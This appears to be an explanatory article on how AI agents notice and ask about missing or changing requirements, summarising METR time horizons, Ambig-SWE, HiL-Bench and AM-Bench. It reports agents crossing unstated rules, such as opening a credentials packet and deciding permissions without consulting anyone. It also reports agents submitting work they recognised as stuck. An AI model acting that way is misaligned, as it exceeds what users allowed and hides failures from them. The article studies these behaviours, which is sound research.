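# How AI Agents Handle Underspecified and Changing Requirements

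## What underspecified and changing tasks are, and why length matters

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, searching files or sending messages. A task is underspecified when its instructions leave out or leave open something the agent needs to produce what the user wants. Most requests between people are underspecified to some degree. Colleagues cope by asking questions, guessing from what they know of one another, and showing a draft before going further. They also adapt when someone changes the request partway through, and an agent on a long task has to do the same.

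### One request and its gaps

Suppose the head of finance at a software company asks an agent to "prepare the quarterly report" and then goes into a meeting. The request has a goal gap because it doesn't specify which report to deliver. People in the company use that name for both the six slides the board gets each quarter and the twenty-page document the bank gets. The request also has a constraint gap because it omits the rule that the board's slides may not name individual customers. An input gap concerns data and tools. Here, the agent has no instruction about whether to take revenue from the accounting ledger or the sales team's dashboard, which differ because sales staff count a contract on the day the customer signs. A context gap is missing background that the head of finance assumes. Everyone in finance knows the report has to address two board members' complaints last quarter about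 how many customers the company was losing, but the agent has only just started and doesn't know about them.

Information in a request can be ambiguous or missing. Ambiguous information has several reasonable readings. For example, if the company's financial year starts in February, "quarterly" could mean the calendar quarter or the financial one. The rule on customer names is missing, because nothing in the request hints at it. A careful reader can find an ambiguity in the text itself, list the readings, and choose one or ask. To notice that something is missing, the agent has to compare the request with its idea of what a complete one would contain. Sometimes it can find the missing information in its own files, such as last quarter's slides, which use "Customer A" and "Customer B" in place of names.

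Two hours later, when half of the slides are finished, the head of finance sends two messages. In the first, she says the board must not see customer names. In the second, she asks for a breakdown by product instead of by region, because the chief executive has just decided to close a product line. The rule on names applied from the start, so the agent would have learned it by asking at the outset, and every slide with a name on it was wrong when the agent made it. The product breakdown is a revised requirement, which the agent could not have discovered by asking earlier. The regional slides were right when the agent made them, and it now has to decide which finished parts it can still use. The distinction is less clear in real cases, since people often find out what they want by looking at a draft. When that happens, an honest answer to an early question later turns out to be wrong.

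### Agents, harnesses and simulated users

Whether an agent's question reaches anybody depends on more than the model. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described the usual agent setup in Filan's podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025. The model receives instructions and the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts through a tool, checks the result and repeats the process. In many versions it proposes several actions, reviews them and selects the best. On METR's longer tasks, a run took about 10 to 50 actions, with considerable reasoning before each.

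The harness, which METR calls a "scaffold", is the software that runs this loop and manages the model's tools and context (the text it receives at each step). A harness may include a tool for sending the user a message and waiting for the reply. Without that tool, a model that detects the two meanings of "quarterly" can only pick one and record the assumption in its output.

Experiments in which agents ask questions also need someone to answer them. Paying people to wait through thousands of runs is expensive, and different people would answer the same question differently. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a second language model that has the hidden requirements and answers the agent's questions. For the quarterly report, the simulated user would have a private list of requirements covering the six slides, the financial quarter, the ledger and the rule on names, and would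 reveal each one only when the agent asked about it. The experimenter can then record which requirements the agent asked about and score the finished slides against the list.

### Why longer tasks are more exposed

Six slides may leave five choices to the agent, and a project of several weeks may leave dozens. Suppose that the agent must settle *n* choices that the user never stated, that it guesses each one correctly with probability *q*, and that the guesses are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are right is then *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

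P(all right) = *q*ⁿ

When *q* is 0.95, the agent has a 77% chance of delivering exactly what the user wanted if the project involves 5 choices, but only an 8% chance if it involves 50. The chance drops below one half at the fourteenth choice. For an even chance with 50 choices, the agent would need to guess each one correctly about 98.6% of the time.

Choices are not all equally doubtful, and this changes what a question is worth. Take 50 choices with the same average of 0.95, but let 40 of them be certain and ten be guesses at 75%. The chance of getting everything right is about 6%, close to the earlier figure. An agent that asks about those ten and gets correct answers goes from 6% to 100%. If it spends ten questions on fifty equally doubtful choices, it goes from 8% to 13%. (The sum leaves out what the questions cost the user.)

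The assumption of independence is too simple, because later choices often build on earlier ones. An agent that takes revenue from the sales dashboard will also use it to compute growth, margins and next quarter's forecast, so one wrong guess makes several slides wrong. In the extreme case, where all fifty choices follow from a single reading of the request, the chance of getting everything right is 95% rather than 8%, but in the other 5% of cases hardly anything is usable. Correlated errors therefore make complete success more likely than independent errors would, but they also make failures worse. An early error also takes more effort to fix than a late one, because more work depends on it.

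Feedback corrects some errors. If the agent or the user catches four out of five wrong guesses in time to fix them, *q* effectively rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the chance for 50 choices rises from 8% to about 60%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) concludes that models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, and also better at reasoning and using tools. A constant *q* per step is therefore a poor model of agents. But that finding comes from software tasks, where many mistakes crash the code or fail a test. A report on the wrong quarter produces no error message, and every formula in it works. Only somebody who knows what the head of finance wanted can see the mistake, so feedback probably corrects fewer mistakes about unstated requirements than mistakes of execution.

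A longer task also gives the user more time for second thoughts, although measuring length in human hours can overstate that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a week of human work much sooner. The task still involves just as many unstated choices, but people have fewer chances to look at the half-finished work and object.

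### What time horizons measure

Claims about how long a task AI can handle mostly rest on METR's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so the horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. To measure human time, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

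The tasks vary greatly in how long they take people. In Filan's interview, Rein gives the example of looking at several file names and deciding which file is likely to hold a password, which takes a few seconds. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data takes some minutes. Repairing a neural network in which somebody has scrambled the embeddings, the numbers that stand for words, takes an expert around eight hours.

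Near a model's 50% horizon, success depends mostly on something about the particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks. The pattern is further evidence against treating a long task as a string of independent risks.

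METR designs its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria", so that they are fair to both the agents and the humans, who generally work from the same instructions. The designers therefore close the goal, constraint, input and context gaps beforehand, as far as they can. Rein said in the interview that METR tells the agent what to do in its tasks, whereas much of the challenge in the real world is working out what to do. METR tried to rate how messy its tasks were on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

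METR has been open about this from the start. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile review by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements, and no task involves interaction with other autonomous agents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far. An agent that cannot finish a job with complete instructions is unlikely to finish it with incomplete ones, so the horizon is better read as an approximate ceiling. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals may change as people work on a project.

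METR measured the effect of background knowledge alone by giving skilled outside contractors jobs that its own engineers had done in their normal work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. Missing context severely slows people down too, so an agent's trouble with it isn't evidence of a defect specific to machines.

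The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at around 110 minutes for the model o3, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of the task suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published a new round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The latest figure is second-hand. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. Lee points out that the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with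 a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The November round also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. However, an open-ended task is not necessarily underspecified. A model can fail to design a good evaluation even when METR has shared everything it knows, and asking the user a question would not help.

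Figures from ordinary work are much lower than those from METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October agents inside the company completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success and estimated that agents met it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times higher.

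The evidence does not support attributing this gap to underspecified requests. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and his overall conclusions hardly changed. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster than the programmers who set METR's times. Missing context may account for some of the rest. A request that is clear between two researchers who share an office can still leave out most of what an agent would need, though nobody would label it ambiguous.

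### Three explanations in dispute

Researchers and engineers disagree about whether the skills needed for long, unclear work develop together with those needed for short, clear work. Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, on his blog Second Thoughts, that they do not. He compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first release of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up, and did not worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions. Scalyr, a service for searching large volumes of log data, took ten years and a team that grew to dozens of engineers, for a total of roughly 100 person-years.

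At Scalyr, fixing faults one by one would have overwhelmed the team. Newman had to review a month of incidents, find a pattern, and identify a single change that would eliminate a whole category of them. Midway through, the largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company rebuilt its strategy around fast, cheap data processing, which had been a minor detail of the original product, and then spent years carrying out the change. Habits that had worked for Writely would often have hindered this work. Newman says large projects strain abilities that he finds lacking in current AI systems: picking out relevant details from a large amount of context, continuing to learn on the job, and examining one's own way of working. Small projects don't require these abilities, so practice on small projects doesn't teach them.

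He also explains why dividing a large project into small tasks does not solve the problem. An engineer understands the whole project slightly better after each subtask, and after twenty of them she may have learned enough to rethink the approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, no agent builds up that understanding. On this account, some of the requirements of a long project do not exist at the start, so nobody can state them or ask about them until they emerge from the work.

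Newman opposes a view from an unpublished forecast he reviewed. Its author argued that an agent that can break up a hard task, notice and correct its mistakes, and plan will progress quickly from long tasks to longer ones, because it is "essentially applying the same skills over and over". There is some support for this, since an hour's work requires many skills that six minutes' work doesn't, but it is hard to name many that ten days' work requires and one day's doesn't. If fewer new skills are needed as tasks get longer, each doubling in length should be easier to achieve than the last. On this view, noticing an ambiguity in the quarterly report task amounts to catching a mistake before making it, and revising the slides is ordinary error correction, so better models would do both without special training.

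The growth of the horizon since Newman wrote does not show which of them is right. He started from a horizon of about two hours and estimated that reaching 100 person-years would take some 16 doublings. That would happen around 2035 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in the early 2030s if the doubling time had shrunk to four months. A horizon of a working week would be more than four doublings in about a year, which is faster than either rate and favours the people who expected quick progress. But his claim is about projects longer than a person-year, which are still far beyond the horizon, and most of the measured gains come from tasks with complete instructions. His own evidence is limited to one engineer's recollection of two projects.

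Newman's reasoning also applies to clarifying questions, though he does not discuss them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earned more reward. This has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. A model that has practised mainly on fully specified problems has had little chance to learn that a problem statement can be incomplete, or that its writer can change her mind.

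Neither side of that argument considers that models may already be able to notice gaps and ask about them, but fail to do so because of how people run them. In METR's procedure, the agent works in the task environment until it finishes or reaches a token or time limit, with no user available to answer questions. This design is sensible when instructions are complete, but such runs cannot show whether a model would have asked. Commercial harnesses vary, and an operator who wants work done overnight has reason to tell the agent never to stop for a question. If this explanation is right, adding a sentence to the prompt and a tool for messaging the user should sharply change the same model's behaviour. If the skills come with general capability, newer models should do better than older ones in the same harness with the same prompt. If Newman's argument carries over, neither changing the setup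 nor using a newer model should be enough, and models should improve only after training on tasks that are themselves long, underspecified and liable to change.

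## Noticing that information is missing

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it or handle the gap in any other way. Logs don't record the moment when an agent realises that "quarterly" could mean two things, so researchers infer noticing from behaviour. They take a task with complete instructions, remove something to make a second version, give both versions to the same agent and check whether it acts differently.

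The complete version of the instructions serves as a control. If an agent asks a question in 90% of runs with reduced instructions and in 90% of runs with complete ones, its questions have nothing to do with what is missing, though the first figure alone would suggest that it spots gaps well. The method can also miss real detection, because most experiments count an agent as noticing a gap only if it asks a question, and an agent may notice a gap and fill it with a guess.

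### Telling complete instructions from reduced ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to software repair. It started with SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problem reports ("issues") that people had filed for 12 Python projects. An agent solves an issue by changing the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Human reviewers had already removed issues that were too vague to solve, so the researchers could treat the originals as complete. They then told GPT-4o, a language model, to summarise each issue, conveying the general problem but leaving out the details an agent would need to solve it.

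On average, the summaries kept less than a tenth of the named entities in the originals. The researchers also compared the summaries with vague reports that people had written, and found that the human reports tended to contain more concrete detail, such as error messages and snippets of code. The gaps in this experiment should therefore be easier to spot than many real ones.

In each run of the detection test, the agent received either the original report or the summary and could ask a user questions. The researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. An ideal agent would ask only when given the summary, while one that always or never asked would be right half the time. The researchers used three versions of the prompt. In the neutral version, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate version, they told it to check carefully that it had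 all the key information before attempting a solution. In the strong version, they told it that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

The table shows each model's accuracy under each prompt. The figures in brackets are the share of summaries on which the model failed to ask, then the share of originals on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
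|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (44%, 8%) | 74% (42%, 10%) | 89% (18%, 3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (81%, 0%) | 84% (9%, 24%) | 76% (10%, 36%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (97%, 0%) | 57% (90%, 2%) | 63% (66%, 6%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% (31%, 30%) | 57% (83%, 8%) | 51% (94%, 4%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (57%, 46%) | 47% (9%, 95%) | 52% (6%, 93%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (100%, 0%) | 50% (100%, 0%) | 50% (100%, 0%) |

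A prompt can change how often a model asks questions without changing how well it distinguishes tasks with missing information from complete ones. Llama 3.1 is the clearest example. It asked questions on 43% of the summaries and 46% of the originals under the neutral prompt, and on 91% and 95% under the moderate prompt, so it still didn't distinguish between them. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the moderate prompt raised the rate of questions on summaries from 19% to 91%, but the model also asked needless questions on 24% of the originals. The strong prompt only added more needless questions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the strong prompt led to more questions on the summaries and fewer on the originals. DeepSeek-V2 asked fewer questions the more the prompt encouraged them, and nobody has explained why.

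Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough for handling underspecified tasks and that models need dedicated training. This fits Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked a question under any prompt. It fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well, since a few sentences of encouragement raised its score from 74% to 89%. The study did not test training, so it cannot show that training would work better. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

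Qwen may have noticed missing information despite its zero. In one recorded run, on an issue about interpreting two-digit years, the model considered several published standards, questioned what the report was referring to, and chose an interpretation that turned out to be right. Such guesses may owe something to memory, since a model that remembers the fix doesn't need to ask about details missing from the summary. SWE-bench Verified is public, and frontier models have memorised many of its problems, which is why *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from a different source.

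The headline figure in *Ambig-SWE*, an improvement of up to 74%, comes from another experiment and does not measure detection. That experiment compares two ways of running agents on the summaries. In the "hidden" setting, the agent had the summary and could not contact anyone. In the "interaction" setting, it also had a simulated user with the full report, and the prompt instructed it to ask for helpful details that the user was holding back, so it didn't have to notice the gap itself. The baseline was also weak, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries to contain too little detail for an agent to solve the issue. The gains look more modest when compared with performance on the original, complete reports. After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that performance, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

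### Gaps that appear only during the work

The gap in a summarised issue is visible from the first line, but many gaps in longer tasks become visible only during the work. An agent preparing the quarterly report learns that the ledger and the sales dashboard disagree only after opening both, perhaps an hour into the job. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built HiL-Bench to test whether agents notice such gaps.

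Human experts modified 150 software tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark, which agents answer by writing SQL queries. To each task, they added three to five "blockers", problems that prevent a correct result until somebody resolves them. About 42% of the blockers are missing information. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

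Every blocker had to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, matter to the result, and have one definite answer. The agent must be unable to guess the answer or find it by searching, and the answer must not appear in the files or database. Resolving one blocker must not reveal another. The blocker must also grow out of the task, as a requirement that a reasonable engineer could have thought of. Trinh and colleagues then ran reference models to confirm that agents could pass at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and that at least one model came close to 90% once it had all the answers.

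The agent can ask for help through a tool called ask_human. A Llama 3.3 model simulates the user, comparing each question with the list of blockers and returning either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". It counts each question as addressing at most one blocker, and in validation it recognised 91% of valid questions, so the scores slightly understate what the agents asked about.

To test whether agents had to explore to find the blockers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and ask_human but no tools for looking at the database. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of these blockers, even if it read its instructions carefully.

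HiL-Bench scores questions with Ask-F1, which combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Suppose the quarterly report has four blockers: which report, which quarter, which source of revenue, and the rule on customer names. One agent asks five questions, of which two settle the report and the quarter and three are about fonts and colours, which aren't blockers. Its precision is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, its recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and its Ask-F1 is about 44%. A second agent asks twenty questions and covers all four blockers. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 20%, so its Ask-F1 is about 33%. With an ordinary average, the second agent would have scored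 higher than the first, at 60% to 45%.

An agent can't score well under this formula by asking about everything. The formula also weights missed blockers and irrelevant questions equally, which is debatable because missing a blocker ruins the whole task, while an irrelevant question takes the user a few seconds to answer.

The next table gives results for four models. The pass rates are pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

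| Tasks | Model | Pass rate, complete information | Pass rate, agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
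| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The fall in pass rates makes agents look worse at noticing missing information than they are, because an agent has to clear every blocker to pass a task. Database tasks contain four blockers on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 found each one independently 61% of the time, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. The recorded figure for three attempts is 39%. Recall is the better measure of noticing, because a model that notices most gaps can still fail most tasks.

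Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and describe three patterns. The GPT models mostly showed one of these, in which they formed a wrong belief and acted on it confidently. They asked one or two questions per task and seldom showed any sign of noticing that information was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation said the column did not exist in the production database. In another, a user wanted mentorship badges, and the model dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

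Claude Opus 4.6 often detects that something is wrong and submits its work anyway. Without the ask_human tool, it had nobody to ask, and it recognised that it was stuck before submitting in nine of the 20 database failures (45%) that involved pursuing the wrong objective. With the tool, it did the same in eight of 20 cases, which is more telling because it could have asked. These samples are small, but they show that noticing a gap does not automatically lead to a question.

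The third pattern is broad and imprecise asking, which Gemini 3.1 Pro showed on database tasks. It asked 6.6 questions per task, compared with Claude's 4.5, but found about as many blockers as Claude and wasted nearly two thirds of its questions.

The researchers' own results suggest that these patterns can change between tasks and model versions, although the researchers call them stable fingerprints of each model family. On software tasks, it was Claude that asked broadly and imprecisely, with a precision of 26%, while Gemini asked fewer and better questions. The newer GPT-5.5, which they tested later, found 53% of all blockers, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, with the same precision. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's asking by training it.

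### Missing goals, context and constraints

Agents notice some kinds of gap better than others. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds directly, using 48 computer tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each has one complete version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context includes which data and tools to use, so it also covers input gaps. For example, one complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives the file's location but doesn't ask for anything.

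The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored all versions against the complete instructions. A run counts as complete if the agent produces the required output and takes the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent breaks none of the original rules, including rules it never saw. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them.

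| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

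Gaps in the goal reduced completion by an average of 57 percentage points. Part of that drop came from agents behaving sensibly. An agent given a file but no request should ask what the user wants, but the scorer marked agents that asked as incomplete because they never received a reply. An agent asked for a suitable summary also failed even if it wrote a good one, because the hidden goal was a line count.

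To estimate how much the questions could have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate on runs with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete instructions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the roughly two thirds of missing-goal runs in which the agent received no usable request and did not ask for one.

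Context gaps lowered completion by 51 points and raised token use from 107,000 to about 174,000 per run (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes). Agents probably used the extra tokens to search. The researchers looked closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, which opened irrelevant sources in 75% of runs with ambiguous context and in about 1% of runs with complete instructions. It may well have noticed that the right source was unclear and tried to find it without asking. If so, the low ask rate for context gaps reflects a preference for searching as much as a failure to notice the gaps.

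Constraint gaps barely affected completion, which stayed within about two points of its level under complete instructions, but compliance fell by 73 points. Agents broke a rule in 78% of the runs they finished, and they asked questions in only 5 or 6% of runs. This is the most worrying result for anybody who delegates real work, because a finished product doesn't show that the agent opened a file it should have left alone. When a goal is missing, the user tends to end up without a finished product, which at least makes the failure visible.

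### Rules that nothing hints at

The zero in the bottom row of the table means that every model failed in every harness, in all 2,880 runs. Such a uniform result suggests a cause in the tasks. If nothing in the request, the files or the tools points to a rule, no agent can notice that the rule is missing, so a score of zero is weak evidence about an agent's abilities.

One of the published examples supports this objection. The agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the tool that fetches the packet warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with the missing constraint removes the ban and the warning, tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and describes the tool as providing the complete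 validation packet for the task. An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but the scorer records a violation. The guidelines for building the tasks allow but don't require this kind of encouragement, so other tasks may be less extreme. The guidelines do call for the restricted tools to remain available under plausible names.

A partial answer to the objection is that an agent can sometimes recognise that an action is risky without knowing of any rule against it. A new employee who found the administrator password for the company's servers would probably ask before using it, even if nobody had mentioned passwords. An agent could reason in the same way about a packet of credentials. In the meeting task, however, the description no longer mentions credentials, so the agent sees them only after opening the packet, by which time the scorer has already recorded the violation.

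The versions with an ambiguous constraint are a fairer test because the uncertainty is explicit. The meeting request still forbids clearly secret material but leaves the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. Agents complied in 47% of these runs. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the tool descriptions misleadingly present the forbidden material as part of the final submission. How often agents asked for clarification is easier to interpret. In 94% of these runs, the agent decided what it was allowed to do without consulting anyone.

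HiL-Bench avoids the problem through its last criterion, which excludes requirements that no reasonable engineer would think of. Many real rules fall between the two designs, like the ban on customer names, which is evident only in last quarter's slides. A good test of noticing missing rules would leave similar evidence in the files and record whether the agent found it and understood what it meant. AM-Bench shows that agents will cross a boundary they cannot see, but it doesn't show how well they notice one when the files contain slight evidence of it. Its result supports the researchers' advice that users should state permissions first.

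### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

Changing how a model runs, while keeping the model the same, can show whether it has an unused ability to notice missing information. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* with an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. A standard single agent reads the issue, explores the code, writes the fix and is also supposed to notice when something is missing. They compared this with a system in which one agent looks for missing information and another does the coding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the two-agent system solved 69.4% of the issues and the single agent solved 61.2%. The two-agent system also asked few questions on simple issues and more on complex ones, which suggests that real gaps prompted the extra questions.

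Both setups used the same model, so its training cannot explain the difference. The model evidently already had some ability to notice missing information, and the single-agent setup left it unused. It is harder to say how much, because a second agent also adds computation and a second reading of the problem, and either might raise the score without improving the detection of gaps. The test material also has the same weakness as that of *Ambig-SWE*, since models may remember some of the fixes.

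Changing the prompt can also help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the agent judges its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better clarification across several benchmarks and models. This distinction helps explain many of the failures above. An agent can be quite sure how to pull revenue from the sales dashboard but have no idea whether the head of finance wants the dashboard's figures. If it makes a single overall judgement, its confidence in the action can hide its doubt about the request.

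Dividing the work leaves many gaps unnoticed. *CONTRA* (2026) compares methods on ClarifyCodeBench, a benchmark of unclear programming requests, using agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It finds that both simple prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. The paper's own method collects a wide range of questions, then keeps only those that matter for the code. With a limit of five questions, it scored highest on all four models. The researchers had an interest in that outcome, but it still supports the idea that the models have unused ability, because here too a change in procedure produced better questions from the same models.

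The harness comparison in AM-Bench suggests that changing the harness can bring out a good deal of unused ability to notice when instructions don't say what to deliver, but very little when they leave out a constraint. Averaged over all five models, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked questions more often than agents in the other three harnesses by about 6 percentage points when the instructions were complete, 10 points when a constraint was missing and 27 points when the goal was missing. The questions about complete instructions were unnecessary, and subtracting those 6 points as a general readiness to ask leaves an increase of 21 points for missing goals and only 4 for missing constraints. The design of the missing-constraint tasks may have left agents with little to notice. The effect also varied by model. When a constraint was ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 29% of runs in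 NullClaw and 1.4% in each of the other harnesses, while two GPT-5.6 models never asked in NullClaw.

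## Deciding whether and when to ask

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to decide whether to ask about it. Asking takes some of the user's time, and the agent's own guess may well be right. Under value-of-information theory, which Dennis Lindley and Ronald Howard developed in the 1950s and 1960s, information is worth getting when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the time, effort or money needed to get it.

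### The ask-or-proceed rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. A guess costs nothing if it is right and *L* if it is wrong, which comes to *p* × *L* on average. A question costs *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of the head of finance's time, including the time she needs to get back into her meeting. The agent doesn't know which colour she wants for the charts, and its guess has a 60% chance of being wrong. She can change the colour herself in two minutes, so guessing would waste 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes on average. That is less than five minutes, so the agent should guess. The agent is also 90% sure that she wants the board's slides rather than the bank's document, but a mistake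 would waste four hours of work. Guessing would then waste 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

An agent that asked about whatever it was least sure of would ask about the colour and guess the report. Dividing both sides of the rule by *L* shows that a question is worthwhile when the agent's doubt exceeds *c* ÷ *L*. For the report, this threshold is 5 ÷ 240, or about 2%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. For the colour, the threshold is above 100%, so no amount of doubt justifies a separate question. The agent could still add the colour to a message it is already sending, because the second question adds only a few seconds.

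These calculations count an hour of the agent's time as equal to an hour of the user's. An agent's time costs much less than a person's, but the head of finance has to wait for the second version, and the board may meet before it is ready. The calculations also assume that she replies and that her reply resolves the ambiguity. If there is only a 50% chance that both happen, the question about the report is worth 12 minutes instead of 24.

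*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in words. It adds that a question can delay the work until the user replies, and that too many questions make users lose confidence in the agent. It leaves the full calculation to future work, so its experiments measure what questions achieve but don't assign a value to the user's time.

### How the answer changes during the work

Suppose the agent works for two of the four hours before asking the user which report to prepare. If it has been working on the wrong one, her answer can save only the remaining two hours. With a 10% chance that it chose the wrong report, asking now saves an expected 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes, which still justifies interrupting her. With less than 50 minutes of work left, the expected saving is under five minutes, which is too little to justify the interruption, so the agent might as well finish and let her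 look at the result.

Other questions keep their value for longer because their answers can still prevent most of the loss late in the task. The agent can replace customer names with "Customer A" and "Customer B" in a few minutes at any stage, and the real names do no damage until the slides go to the board. Asking about names just before sending the slides is therefore worth nearly as much as asking at the start.

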